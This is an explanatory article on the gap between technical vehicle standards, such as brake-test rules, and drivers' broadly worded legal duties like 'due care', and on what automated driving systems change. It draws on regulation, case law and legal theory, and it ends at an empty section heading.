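# The semantic normative gap between technical vehicle standards and drivers' legal duties

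## Two sets of rules for one car

A car is subject to one set of rules as a manufactured product and another as something a person drives on a public road. Manufacturers must meet technical standards, which set measurable requirements for the vehicle or its parts, such as the brakes, lights and steering. Some of these standards are binding regulations, and others are documents that industry bodies publish. Drivers must obey traffic law, which contains exact rules, such as speed limits, and much broader duties, such as the British duty to drive with "due care and attention".

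For about a century, hardly anyone had to work out how the two bodies of rules fit together. Automated driving systems (ADS) have changed that. An ADS is hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task while switched on, without human supervision. The company that designs an ADS is designing both a part of the car and how the car will behave in traffic.

### Who answers for the brakes

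Braking shows how the law has traditionally divided duties between a car's makers and its driver. The example comes from *Smart Automotive Technology Adherence to the Law*, a preprint in which McLachlan, Neil and colleagues (2021), a group of computer scientists and lawyers, asked whether engineers could build traffic law into a car's software. Detailed rules govern the design and manufacture of brakes; the preprint cites a 1985 European directive on the braking devices of certain vehicles and their trailers. The designer, the brake supplier and the manufacturer that fits the brakes to the car must all know and follow these rules, but they don't have to make sure that the driver brakes when a cyclist swerves.

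The driver is responsible for deciding when to brake, but doesn't need to understand how the brakes work. Due care includes braking when a collision threatens and not braking when that might cause one. A driver who stops abruptly on a clear motorway for no reason can break the law even if the brakes work perfectly.

Lawyers call the person or body that must follow a rule its *norm addressee*. The norm addressee is the manufacturer for the brake rules and the driver for the duty of care. This suits both, because an engineer can design brakes without deciding when a careful person would slow down, and a driver can slow down without knowing how the hydraulics work.

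### The semantic normative gap

The convenience has a price, and the same paper gave it a name. Technical regulations, its authors wrote, exist "ultimately to enable drivers to drive lawfully", but they never spell the connection out. They called this the *semantic normative gap*: the missing explicit link between precise rules for building vehicles and the broadly worded duties of those who drive them. The term dates from the preprint of September 2021, whose authors include the Edinburgh legal scholar Burkhard Schafer, and McLachlan and colleagues kept the passage almost word for word in the journal version of 2022. (Safety engineers also speak of a "semantic gap", by which Habli, Lawton and colleagues mean that the normal conditions for a complete specification of what a system should do are absent. That is a different problem, though an automated car can have both.)

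The passage makes three claims at once, and it helps to take them apart.

One problem is that the link between technical standards and drivers' legal duties is unstated. A brake regulation sets how well the brakes must perform. It does not mention the driver's duty to avoid a collision, or explain how much of that duty a driver meets by having good brakes.

The two sets of rules also differ in wording. Technical standards mostly consist of precise rules, whose content is fixed before anyone acts. McLachlan and colleagues describe them as instructions that an engineer can carry out without interpreting them. Drivers' duties are mostly open standards, which are legal requirements, like "due care", whose content is settled case by case. McLachlan and colleagues don't regard this as bad drafting. Vague terms can cover situations that no legislator foresaw, and they leave room to balance competing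 values. The paper's claim is only that driver laws "typically" use such terms, and there are exceptions, such as a 30 mph limit, which is as precise as anything in a brake regulation.

McLachlan and colleagues also think that technical standards are fairly straightforward to formalise, that is, to translate into logic or code that a computer can process, and easier to formalise than rules in any other field of law. Drivers' duties are harder to formalise because applying them takes knowledge of the social world as well as the physical one. For example, a person who sees a ball roll out between parked cars expects a child to follow, without needing a traffic code to say so.

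Any one of these three claims can be true without the others. A legislature could state the link by adding a sentence to each vehicle regulation about the driving duty it serves, but "due care" would remain just as vague. If it instead replaced "due care" with numerical limits, engineers would still have to work out which component must do what for the car to meet them. Vague rules tend to be hard to formalise, but a precise rule with many exceptions can also be awkward to put into code. A proposal to "close the gap" may therefore address only one of the three claims.

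The premise is also a little too broad, because many vehicle rules have little to do with lawful driving. Airbags and crash structures protect people in a crash, whoever was at fault, and the paper notes that manufacturing rules set minimum protection for occupants and other road users in accidents. The premise does fit the equipment a person uses to drive, such as brakes, steering, lights and mirrors. That equipment is still most of what matters here, because it is what an ADS takes over.

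### Rules that already cross the boundary

McLachlan and colleagues admit that their two-sided picture is oversimplified, and some rules have always belonged to both sides. The most familiar is the roadworthiness inspection, known as the MOT test in the United Kingdom and the Warrant of Fitness in New Zealand. The driver or owner must keep the car roadworthy and submit it for regular checks, and is therefore responsible for the condition of parts they did not design, such as the brakes. McLachlan and colleagues call such requirements "bridging rules". These rules extend technical requirements to motorists but do not specify for manufacturers what careful driving involves.

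Some speed rules work in the other direction, turning a driver's duty into a requirement on the vehicle. A legislature that wants slower traffic can forbid drivers to speed, or it can require manufacturers to build vehicles that cannot exceed the legal limit. McLachlan and colleagues call the second approach "compliance through architecture" and give the British moped as an example. In 1977 a revised legal definition set a maximum design speed of 30 mph for mopeds, and manufacturers had to fit a governor, a device that limits speed. (The paper reports later revisions to 50 and then 45 mph, but these figures are almost certainly in kilometres per hour.) The method is crude, because a cap of about 30 mph does not stop a rider from doing 28 in a 20 mph zone or taking a wet corner too fast.

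The idea of using a machine to keep drivers within the law is nearly as old as the car. Scientific American's *Automatic Speed Governor*, an article from the age of chauffeurs, opens with a car owner who intends to obey the speed laws but ends up in court because the chauffeur did not. The governor was meant to spare owners this by keeping chauffeurs from speeding.

In an article reposted under the title *Traffic Control Box*, the historian Lee Vinsel describes a test that the American inventor Charles Adler Jr. held on Falls Road in Baltimore in December 1925. When a specially prepared car reached a dangerous curve, magnetic plates in the road surface were to activate a governor connected to the engine and slow the car to 24 km/h. Adler had first developed the system for railroad crossings. Unlike a moped's governor, it was designed to limit speed only at a particular place. A duty of care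 ordinarily requires drivers to slow for a bend without specifying a speed, so they must use their judgement, but Adler's system replaced that judgement with a fixed speed.

According to Adafruit's *Early Automotive 'Automatic Speed-Control System'* (2016), the demonstration worked, but the invention never became widespread. It needed magnets in the road and a governor in each car, so neither the road authority nor the manufacturer could have made it work alone. By 1936 Adler was promoting a more modest system. *Danger Spots*, a newspaper report from that year in the Papers Past archive, describes a traffic signal that hung over the road just before a curve and normally showed red. About 70 feet before the signal, an illuminated sign showed the maximum safe speed, and a sound detector in the lane controlled the signal. This later system relied on the driver to slow down in response to the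 sign and signal, rather than controlling the car directly.

Software has revived the earlier ambition. In the late 1990s the American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig popularised the idea that computer code can regulate conduct much as law does. McLachlan and colleagues argue that compliance by architecture becomes more feasible as software controls more of the car, and they see the automated car as the furthest point of this trend.

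### Who checks the vehicle, and who checks the driver

The two sets of rules also have different enforcers. One of the two main systems for enforcing vehicle rules is *type approval*, which the law requires in the European Union, Britain and many other places. Before a vehicle type goes on sale, an authority certifies that its design meets the technical requirements, and the manufacturer must then build cars that conform to that design. Many of the requirements come from a United Nations forum that harmonises vehicle regulations so that a company can sell the same car in many countries.

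The United States relies on self-certification. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issues binding Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and manufacturers certify that their vehicles comply before selling them. NHTSA checks compliance mainly afterward, through investigations and recalls. For example, *Musk's Robotaxis Under Investigation For Dodging Safety Standards* (Bode, 2026) reported in September 2026 that NHTSA was investigating Tesla's Cybercab, a driverless taxi, when the vehicles were already operating in Austin. NHTSA was updating its standards for automated vehicles at the time, but the existing ones still applied.

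America also divides the two bodies of rules between two levels of government. According to NHTSA's 2016 *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy*, the federal government regulates vehicles and equipment, while the states license human drivers, write and enforce traffic laws, regulate insurance and liability, and inspect vehicles if they choose to. Where a federal standard covers some aspect of a vehicle's performance, a federal statute bars states from applying a different standard to the same aspect. Without such a rule, a car might be legal in one state and illegal in the next. Traffic laws vary from place to place, and a human driver who crosses a state line is expected to adapt.

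This division caused little trouble as long as every car had a human driver. Federal standards governed the brakes, while state law governed the driver's decision to use them.

### When the equipment drives

How far a car has moved from that position depends on its level of automation. *Automated driving regulations* (Sever and Contissa, 2024) summarises the six levels defined by SAE International, an engineering body. At level 0 the human drives, though the car may give warnings or brake in an emergency. Level 1 adds help with either steering or speed, and level 2 helps with both at once, for example by keeping the car in the middle of its lane while holding a distance from the vehicle ahead. At level 3 the system drives under limited conditions, and the human must be ready to take over. A level 4 system needs no human to take over, but still works only under specific conditions. Level 5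 has no such restriction.

An ADS is a system at level 3, 4 or 5. Engineers call the conditions it is designed for, such as roads, speeds and weather, its *operational design domain*. In 2022, Mercedes' Drive Pilot, which Sever and Contissa describe as the first fully certified level 3 system, was limited to stretches of German motorway at up to 60 km/h. The levels describe who does the work of driving and where, not how well a system drives.

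Sever and Contissa regard the step from level 2 to level 3 as the largest, because from level 3 on the driver may legally stop watching the road and the manufacturer may become liable for a crash. NHTSA's policy draws its main line at the same point, based on whether the system relies on a human driver while it is engaged. A level 2 car may steer and brake for miles, but a person is still supposed to supervise it and still owes the duty of care.

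The division between federal rules for vehicles and state rules for drivers starts to break down when software takes over the driving, and American regulators have noticed. NHTSA wrote in 2016 that as equipment takes over driving tasks, its own work would increasingly resemble "licensing" a non-human "driver", although licensing drivers is a state responsibility. The law firm Wiley concluded in *DOT Releases Federal Automated Vehicle Policy* that once software drives, the driver is part of the vehicle and so falls to the federal regulator. The policy itself, however, suggested that states might deem the automated driving system (ADS) to be the driver under traffic laws, which would leave the same software under federal authority as equipment and under state authority as a driver.

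That policy was guidance, and the government soon replaced it with another document, *A Vision for Safety*, according to Safe Home Alabama's *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*. The dispute over authority continues. The *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*, a bill in the U.S. Congress, concerns NHTSA's authority over vehicles with an ADS. One clause, quoted in the law firm Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*, would stop states from prohibiting the sale of an ADS whose manufacturer has developed a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A House committee advanced the bill by 12 votes to 11 in February 2026, after one of the bill's two sponsors had withdrawn her support, Smart Cities Dive (2026) reported. Federal power over the states was one point of contention.

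The same difficulty arises in international law. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires every moving vehicle to have a driver. A legal opinion by the Swiss Institute of Comparative Law (ISDC, 2022) explains that, under a 2022 amendment, a vehicle satisfies this requirement if it is using an ADS that complies with national and international regulations. Meeting the rules for manufacturers can therefore satisfy a rule about drivers. The rules for manufacturers also depend on traffic law. Westhofen and colleagues, in the workshop proceedings edited by Borges, Satoh and Schweighofer (2022), point out that UN regulations require developers to demonstrate that an ADS complies with local traffic rules.

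In the braking example, the same company now does both jobs. Its engineers must still fit brakes that meet the numerical performance requirements in a regulation. They must also write the software that decides when to brake, months or years before the car meets the cyclist, and the law's main guidance for that decision is still a phrase written for a human driver.

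## How technical vehicle standards achieve precision

*UN Regulation No 13-H* (2023) is an international rule on the brakes of passenger cars and light vans. It comes from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which hosts the forum that harmonises vehicle regulations, and the EU publishes the text in its Official Journal. The regulation runs to sixty pages and covers details such as the markings beside the brake-fluid reservoir and the colour of warning lamps. Its central test requires a driver to stop a car from 100 km/h.

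### One stop from 100 km/h

A manufacturer seeking type approval submits a car that represents the type, and a body called a technical service runs the approval tests on it at a track. The basic test, Type-0, measures ordinary braking with cold brakes, and "cold" is itself a defined term.

| What the test fixes | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Brake temperature | 65–100 °C on the hottest axle before each stop |
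| Load | Fully laden, then the same test unladen |
| Road and weather | Level, good adhesion, no wind that could affect the result |
| Starting speed | 100 km/h, with the engine disconnected |
| Force on the pedal | 65–500 newtons |
| Stopping distance | At most 70 m |
| Mean deceleration | At least 6.43 m/s² |
| Behaviour | Car stays in a 3.5 m lane; no locked wheels above 15 km/h |

Much of this detail prevents misleadingly good results. The upper limit on pedal force means that a car can't pass just because the test driver is strong. Disconnecting the engine removes its drag, which would otherwise help slow the car. Many electric cars also brake by using their motion to recharge the battery, and the regulation counts only the minimum braking that the system's design guarantees. Testing with a full battery satisfies that condition, so a manufacturer can't shorten the stopping distance by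 using a half-empty one.

The 70 m limit comes from a formula. If *v* is the test speed in km/h, the stopping distance in metres may not exceed:

0.1*v* + 0.0060*v*²

At 100 km/h, 0.1*v* gives 10 m and 0.0060*v*² gives 60 m. A car slowing at a constant 6.43 m/s² needs 60 m to stop from that speed, so the distance limit and the deceleration limit describe the same braking effort. The other 10 m is the distance the car covers in 0.36 seconds at its starting speed, which in effect allows for the braking force to build up after the driver touches the pedal.

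Deceleration varies during a real stop, so the regulation also specifies which part of the stop to measure. The "mean fully developed deceleration" is an average over the distance in which the car slows from 80% to 10% of its starting speed, which in this test means from 80 to 10 km/h. If that distance is *s* metres, the average is (80² − 10²) ÷ (25.92 × *s*), where 25.92 includes the unit conversion. A car that takes 37.8 m averages 6.43 m/s² and passes, while one that takes 40 m averages 6.08 m/s² and fails.

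These figures are still current. A paper from the UN's recent review of its rules for automated driving gives the same speed, formula and deceleration. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, lists the paper.

Further tests apply the same method to harder conditions. In one, the driver heats the brakes with 15 applications at 45-second intervals and then stops again. The hot brakes must still deliver 75% of the required deceleration, which allows a stopping distance of up to 90 m from 100 km/h.

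### Why the answer has to come first

A technical service applies the brake rule before anyone has bought the car, so it cannot judge the brakes by how they perform in real emergencies. The manufacturer also has to know what will pass before it pays for tooling and production. If the type meets the requirements, the authority must grant approval and has no further discretion to consider whether the brakes would suit everyday driving in the rain.

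Each approved car carries a mark with the letter E and the number of the approving country (11 is the United Kingdom), and other countries that apply the current version of the regulation must accept the approval. A government is unlikely to agree to this unless a pass in a foreign laboratory means the same as a pass at home. The regulation therefore also requires instruments that measure speed and distance to within 1%.

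All this makes the rule easy to formalise, as McLachlan and colleagues said of technical standards in general. Each term in the pass mark is a quantity that can be measured in known units. Once the technical service has confirmed the test conditions, the car passes if its stopping distance is at most 0.1*v* + 0.0060*v*² and its mean deceleration is at least 6.43 m/s². A program can apply that rule to a file of recorded numbers without information about why the driver braked, who was in the road or what a sensible person would have done.

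### What "objective" means in American law

US law requires this kind of precision. The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 required every federal safety standard to be practicable, meet the need for safety and be "stated in objective terms". Manufacturers certify their own cars and face penalties if they are wrong, so they need to know that a government test will give the same result as their own.

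The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, interpreted the word "objective" strictly in *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation* (1972). Carmakers had challenged a safety standard that would in practice have required airbags by August 1975. To check compliance, testers would crash a car with a dummy inside and measure the forces on the dummy. The dummy had to match a loose specification that SAE, the engineering body, had written for a research tool. Permissible dummies could have stiff or floppy necks, which would produce different head readings in the same crash. The chest and head specifications left similar room for variation.

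The majority held that the dummy did not meet the requirements for an objective test. In its view, such a test must be able to give identical results when repeated under exactly the same conditions. It must also settle the matter decisively through a rational procedure, and base the verdict on instrument readings rather than "the subjective opinions of human beings".

To get round the problem, NHTSA had said it would not treat a car as non-compliant if the manufacturer's own properly run test showed a pass, the agency's showed a failure, and the dummies explained the difference. The court called this assurance "illusory". NHTSA would still have had to judge whether the manufacturer had tested properly and whether the dummies had caused the difference, which were the sort of judgements the statute was meant to exclude.

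The court struck out the dummy specification and ordered the airbag requirement delayed until a reasonable time after NHTSA issued a better specification. In the same decision, however, it held that NHTSA could require safety technology that did not yet exist. A standard could set a very difficult goal, provided manufacturers could tell in advance how the agency would measure success.

Judge Miller, who dissented in part, thought that "objective" meant only "measurable". He cited a Senate report that gave brakes as an example, saying the regulator would measure how well they worked and leave the details of their design alone. The airbag standard also included a rollover test in which no part of the dummy could leave the passenger compartment, which a person would check by looking. Miller argued that the majority's definition would invalidate even this plain requirement.

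Miller's argument about the rollover test has some merit, but the disagreement matters little for driving duties. A federal standard that required a car to "drive with due care" would fail on either reading, because there is no instrument or unit for measuring care.

### Softer words in technical rules

Technical vehicle standards are more precise than driver law, but the UN brake regulation still requires some judgement. Its test road must offer "good adhesion", and the car must stop without "abnormal vibrations". The general test conditions give no number for either phrase. The *Chrysler* court might not have accepted "good adhesion", since a car stops in a shorter distance on a grippier track.

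The main body of the regulation is worded even more loosely. The ordinary brakes must halt the car "safely, speedily and effectively", and if part of the system fails, the rest must stop it "within a reasonable distance". A court could use the same phrase in a judgment about careless driving, but here an annex requires the remaining brakes to achieve a mean deceleration of at least 2.44 m/s², or a stop in about 168 m from 100 km/h. The annex therefore settles what counts as compliance before any car is tested, whereas the duty of "due care" has no such annex.

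The standards set fewer numerical requirements for electronic systems. According to a footnote, uniform test procedures do not yet exist for failures in electronic brake controls. Until they do, the manufacturer must analyse possible failures and their effects, then discuss and agree the analysis with the technical service. This duty is binding, but two competent laboratories might judge the same analysis differently.

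Driver assistance takes this much further. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers level 2 systems, which a human must supervise. Its introduction explains that the wording of each requirement depends on what the system can achieve and what an assessor can check:

- "The system shall" introduces something that the system must always do, including in every relevant test.
- "The system shall aim to" introduces something that it should generally do, although circumstances may make this inappropriate or impossible, and outside disturbances may change the result.
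- "The system shall be designed to" applies where performance is hard to test directly, so that an assessor does better to examine the design, for example the strategies by which the system controls the car.

The last of these phrases applies to traffic law. When the system itself starts a manoeuvre, such as a lane change, it "shall be designed to" follow national traffic rules. The introduction states that full compliance might not be achievable, because the rules are complex and differ between countries, and that the driver's continued involvement is meant to make up the difference. When the driver starts the manoeuvre, the system only assists and does not ensure compliance. The driver remains responsible in both cases.

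The assessment changes along with the language. The authority still uses track tests, but it also audits the manufacturer's documents, tests the car on public roads and relies on the manufacturer to monitor the system after sale. Some terms remain exact, such as "risk of imminent collision", which is defined as a situation in which braking at less than 5 m/s² could not prevent the crash. The less exact phrases tend to appear where the regulation deals with behaviour in traffic rather than the performance of a part.

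The precision of a technical standard depends on having a good measure of what the standard is meant to achieve, not on having engineers write it. Engineers can write a precise brake rule because stopping distance is a good enough measure of what they want from brakes. They have found no equally good measure of lawful driving, and when they regulate a system that does some of the driving, their wording starts to resemble a driver's duty.

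### The driver inside the vehicle rules

Technical standards also assume that somebody is driving. The UN brake regulation defines the brake "control" as the part that the driver operates directly, and it measures stopping distance from the moment the driver begins to operate it. The driver must be able to brake from the driving seat without letting go of the steering control. If a hydraulic circuit fails, a red lamp must light up where the driver can see it, even in daylight. The regulation also covers braking that a computer starts, and requires the car's brake lights to come on when the resulting deceleration exceeds 1.3 m/s², but it still assumes a person in the driving seat.

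The warning lamp illustrates the semantic normative gap. The manufacturer has met its obligation if the lamp works. The driver then decides whether to pull over or carry on, and the driver's duties are in a different body of law. In a car without a driver, the lamp could meet every technical requirement and nobody would have a legal duty to act on it.

Regulators spent much of 2026 dealing with such assumptions. In June the UN forum adopted amendments to roughly 90 existing regulations alongside its new regulation on ADS, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*. The amendments clarify how the older rules apply to vehicles with an ADS, including those without traditional driver controls. UNECE's *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems* (2026) counted 92 proposed amendments to 88 regulations. The expert groups had settled questions such as how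 to run tests and the roles of a vehicle's users, but were still working on crash protection for one category of vehicle and on lamps that would mark a car as automated.

Even crash-protection rules can assume a driver. UNECE's *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems* (2025) lists Regulation No. 12, which protects drivers from the steering mechanism in a crash, among the texts for amendment. In a car without a steering wheel, there is no driver who needs this protection.

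The United States has adapted its rules one standard at a time. NHTSA reviewed 81 federal safety standards to see how they apply to unconventional designs, particularly those with an ADS, and in 2026 it proposed a series of changes under an automated-vehicle framework from the previous year. NHTSA's *Modernization of FMVSS No. 102 To Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles* (2026) would drop the requirement for a gear-position display in automated vehicles without manual controls. Another proposal would change where manufacturers must fix the tyre information placard from the "driver's side" to the "left" side, because many automated vehicles have no driver's side (National Law Review, 2026).

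These changes were not yet law at the start of December 2026. 凤凰网's *美国无方向盘无踏板自动驾驶车辆联邦法规即将落地，特斯拉Cybercab合规路径将明确* (2026), a Chinese news report of 3 December, said that amendments had been proposed to six standards. NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, had said that final rules would follow soon, but the existing rules apply until then. ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026) reported that in July NHTSA cleared Amazon's Zoox to charge for rides in vehicles without steering wheels, subject to state and local approval. Tesla certified its Cybercab without seeking an exemption, although the car has no steering wheel, pedals or exterior mirrors, and NHTSA is investigating the basis for that certification. Tesla had until 30 October to answer, and 凤凰网 found no public progress since.

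On 26 June 2026, NHTSA proposed changes to its brake standards, and it later extended the comment period by 30 days. Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the main changes. Only vehicles with manual driving controls would still need a brake pedal. In other vehicles, "service brake control" would mean the component that turns an electronic command into braking force, and the warning lamp would have to be visible from every seat. The required stopping distances would stay the same.

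In its *Comments on Modernization of FMVSS No 135 To Accommodate ADS Equipped Vehicles*, AAMVA cautioned NHTSA against allowing manufacturers to remove manual brake controls. AAMVA represents motor vehicle and law enforcement administrators in the United States and Canada, whose staff deal with automated vehicles at the roadside and in emergencies.

The proposal would also change the point from which testers measure stopping distance. They would still measure from the moment the driver applies force to the pedal in cars that have one, but from the moment the ADS sends the braking command in cars that don't. NHTSA regards the two as equivalent, and for testing brakes they are. Neither measurement includes the distance the car travels while a human or a computer notices a cyclist and decides what to do, which at 100 km/h is nearly 28 m every second. The brake standard has never counted that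 distance, because it was the driver's responsibility. NHTSA acknowledges this limit in *Trump's Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs*. The amended standard would ensure that automated vehicles "can physically stop when commanded", while separate requirements, still in development and subject to the same demand for objectivity, would cover how they perform in traffic.

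## Why drivers' duties are worded broadly

When a British driver hits a cyclist, having good brakes is not much of a defence, because the court will consider what the driver did before braking. The statute gives the court only a brief description of the conduct required. Section 3 of the *Road Traffic Act 1988* (1988) makes it an offence to drive in public "without due care and attention" or without reasonable consideration for others. For a long time, courts worked out what this meant case by case. The *Road Safety Act 2006* (2006) then added a definition to the 1988 Act, in section 3ZA, but that definition is itself an open standard.

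### The careless driving test

Under section 3ZA, a person drives without due care and attention "if (and only if)" the driving "falls below what would be expected of a competent and careful driver". The court compares how the accused drove with how such a driver would have driven in the same situation, and convicts if the accused drove worse. Parliament did not specify a reaction time, following distance or speed for this imaginary driver. British law and UN rules now apply the same benchmark to automated driving.

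The Act does specify what the imaginary driver knows. The court assumes that this driver knows what anyone in the accused's position should have known, so an accused who missed a school sign can't rely on not having seen it. The court also includes anything the evidence shows the accused knew. For example, if a bend looks harmless but the accused lives nearby and knows that it ices over on cold mornings, the court will ask how a careful and competent driver who knew about the ice would have taken the bend.

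The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales, *Road Traffic*, lists several other facts that have no place in the comparison. The driver's own skill is irrelevant, so a nervous beginner and a racing driver face the same test. Previous convictions don't count, and drink or drugs count only if there is evidence that they impaired the driving. An injury or a death doesn't turn a collision into careless driving. The CPS tells prosecutors to judge how serious a misjudgement was by the nature of the error, regardless of its consequences.

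The harm a driver causes affects which offence they have committed. Causing death by careless driving is a separate crime, and in 2022 Parliament added the offence of causing serious injury by careless, or inconsiderate, driving. Both use the same test of how the person drove.

Parliament also made an exception about skill in 2022. When trained police drivers are driving for police purposes, the court compares them with a "competent and careful constable" who has had the same training. Police training is written down in detail, so it could have served as a checklist in place of the comparison, but the CPS warns prosecutors against using it that way. A constable can depart from the training without driving carelessly, or follow it and still drive carelessly.

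The offence of driving without reasonable consideration also requires that the driving inconvenienced somebody. The CPS's examples include splashing pedestrians by driving through a puddle, dazzling oncoming drivers and alarming bus passengers. They also include driving unnecessarily slowly, so a driver can't be sure of staying within the law by being as cautious as possible.

The prosecution doesn't always have to show exactly what went wrong. If a collision happens and there is no sign of a mechanical defect, illness or any other explanation, a court may infer from the collision itself that the driver was careless.

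### "Must" and "should" in the Highway Code

Courts can turn to a more detailed text, *The Highway Code*, which is the official guide for road users in England, Scotland and Wales. Rules containing "MUST" or "MUST NOT" are legal requirements, and each cites the legislation that makes a breach a crime. Rules with softer wording, such as "should" or "do not", are advice. Ignoring the advice isn't an offence in itself, but section 38(7) of the *Road Traffic Act* allows either side in a court case to use the failure as evidence.

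Under Rule H2, a driver MUST give way to a pedestrian on a zebra crossing and should give way to one waiting to cross. Driving past someone who is waiting is not a crime, but if it contributes to a collision, the prosecution can use the rule to help show what a careful and competent driver would have done.

Such evidence doesn't decide the case. *Lac and others v Clayton* (2009) was a civil claim against a driver who had struck three men near their damaged car on a flyover. The driver argued they were partly to blame because they had not followed the Code's advice about moving to safety. The trial judge thought the Code applied only by analogy, and that it was not obvious how anyone could follow it on a flyover. The Court of Appeal held that the judge was free to reach that conclusion.

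In the Code, "must" and "should" indicate a rule's legal force, not how precise it is. The duty of due care is among the "MUST NOT" rules, although it is a very open standard. The advice on overtaking cyclists includes a figure of at least 1.5 metres at speeds of up to 30 mph, so it would be much easier to program into a vehicle than the duty of due care.

### The general duty elsewhere

The German road traffic regulations, the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung* (2013), begin with the general duty. Section 1 requires everyone in traffic to be constantly cautious and considerate of one another. They must not harm or endanger anyone else, or obstruct or inconvenience others more than the circumstances make unavoidable. This duty concerns the effect on other people, whereas a British court compares the accused with another driver. The German rule also tolerates some inconvenience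 but makes no similar allowance for danger.

The 1968 Vienna Convention, a treaty intended to make traffic rules more uniform between countries, contains similar duties. Article 7 requires road users to avoid behaviour likely to endanger or obstruct traffic, endanger people or damage property. Under Article 13, drivers must adjust their speed to the circumstances so that they can stop within the distance they can see ahead and short of any foreseeable obstruction.

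Many American states have a "basic speed law". California's forbids anyone to drive faster than is reasonable or prudent, having due regard for weather, visibility, traffic, and the surface and width of the road. This applies in addition to the posted limit, so a driver doing 60 mph on a road with a 65 mph limit can break the law in thick fog. The law doesn't specify how much a driver must slow down for each factor.

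Drivers must also follow many precise rules, which German law often puts next to the open standards. Section 3 of the regulations requires drivers to adapt their speed to the road, the traffic, the weather, the vehicle and their own abilities. It then sets a maximum of 50 km/h when fog, snow or rain cuts visibility below 50 metres. Lorries over 3.5 tonnes must keep at least 50 metres behind the vehicle in front when they travel faster than 50 km/h on a motorway.

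Drivers overtaking a cyclist used to have to leave "sufficient" space, but the regulations did not specify a distance, as ASV Bremen, the city's road authority, explained in a leaflet. A 2020 amendment set a minimum of 1.5 metres in built-up areas and 2 metres elsewhere.

Numerical limits have not replaced the broadly worded duties. The limit in fog applies "unless a lower speed is called for", and the passing distance is only a minimum. A driver who leaves exactly 1.5 metres when passing a wobbling seven-year-old may still be breaking the law, because section 3 requires drivers to rule out any danger to children. Technical standards also contain vague terms, such as the "good adhesion" of a brake-test track, so the two bodies of rules differ in degree.

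### Why legislatures can't list everything

Germany could presumably put numbers on other vague terms, as it did for "sufficient" space, but no legislature could do so for all of them. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained why in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961).

Hart's example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers a car, but it might not cover an electric toy car. Rules of interpretation would reduce the doubt but not remove it, because they are also written in general words. Hart used the term *open texture* to mean that however well a general rule works in ordinary cases, it will be unclear how it applies in some others.

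More careful drafting can't solve the problem, because lawmakers can't foresee every combination of facts and haven't fully decided what they want. Whoever banned vehicles from the park preferred peace and quiet to cars, but never weighed that quiet against children's pleasure in toy cars, because the question hadn't come up. A legislature that insists on a fixed answer anyway decides "in advance, but also in the dark", as Hart put it.

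The American legal scholar Lon Fuller thought Hart relied too much on the meanings of single words. In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, Fuller (1958) answered an earlier version of the argument with an imaginary law against sleeping in railway stations. One defendant was a passenger who dozed off upright at 3 a.m. while waiting for a delayed train. The other was a man who settled down for the night with a blanket and pillow, but was arrested before he fell asleep. Taken literally, the law applies only to the passenger, although it was obviously meant to stop people like the man with the blanket. Fuller concluded that even easy cases are easy only because people can see what a rule is for. If he was right, a programmer can't assume that a short, exact traffic rule can be applied without judgement.

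Hart described "due care" as a "variable standard", which lawmakers adopt on purpose when they can't name the specific actions to require or forbid, but people know the situations well enough to share a sense of what is reasonable. He discussed it separately from open texture, which affects the edges of every rule, including the rules for brakes, and so is not the main reason why "due care" is so broad.

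On this account, due care is meant to get people to take precautions against serious harm without giving up too much else. Drivers give up almost nothing by stopping, looking and listening at a junction, unless a passenger is bleeding to death on the way to hospital. Nobody can list all such situations beforehand or decide how to balance the interests in each. The law therefore leaves the balancing to the driver, and a court may correct the result later.

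Precise rules work well where one fact nearly always outweighs the rest. Hart mentions the rule about which side of the road to use. Left or right would do equally well, but everyone has to make the same choice, and there are few good reasons for exceptions. Much the same is true of stopping at a red light. A precise rule works less well for how fast to pass a parked ice-cream van, because the right speed depends on several facts and no single one nearly always outweighs the others.

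### What precision costs

Hart's argument leaves open how many precise rules a legislature should write. The American legal economist Louis Kaplow treated that as a question of cost. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes precise rules from open standards by when their content is settled. A rule such as a 55 mph limit is settled before anyone drives, while a standard such as a ban on "excessive" speed gets its content afterwards, when a court decides whether a driver's speed was excessive.

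Precise rules usually take more work to write, because somebody must study the problem and choose the number. Open standards usually take more work to apply, because people, and then courts, have to determine what the standard requires. Suppose a precise rule takes 100 units of work to write and 1 each time someone applies it, while an open standard takes 10 to write and 4 each time.

| Number of uses | Precise rule | Open standard |
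|---|---|---|
| 10 | 110 | 50 |
| 30 | 130 | 130 |
| 100 | 200 | 410 |

After *n* uses, the precise rule has cost 100 + *n* and the open standard 10 + 4*n*. The totals are equal at 30 uses, and the precise rule costs less after that. On these figures, the law should use precise rules for situations that arise often.

In that calculation, one rule fits every use. Kaplow adds that varied circumstances favour open standards, because a rule written for one situation may be no use in the next. Suppose drivers meet 1,000 different situations, five times each. Separate precise rules would cost 105,000 in total (100,000 to write and 5,000 to apply), while a single open standard covering every situation would cost 20,010.

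A situation that comes up 10,000 times, such as reaching a red light, costs 40,000 to handle under the open standard but 10,100 under a precise rule. Total cost is lowest when lawmakers write precise rules for the few situations that recur often and leave the rest to the open standard. Traffic law roughly follows this pattern.

People often criticise precise rules as crude because they prohibit some harmless conduct and allow some harmful conduct. Kaplow attributed this problem to simplicity and separated it from the question of when the law's content is decided. A 30 mph limit is crude because it stays the same in fog. Germany's rule for poor visibility is just as precise but accounts for fog. A legislature could also add rain, worn tyres and the time of day, but human drivers would soon be unable to remember the rule, let alone apply it while driving.

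### Relying on what drivers already know

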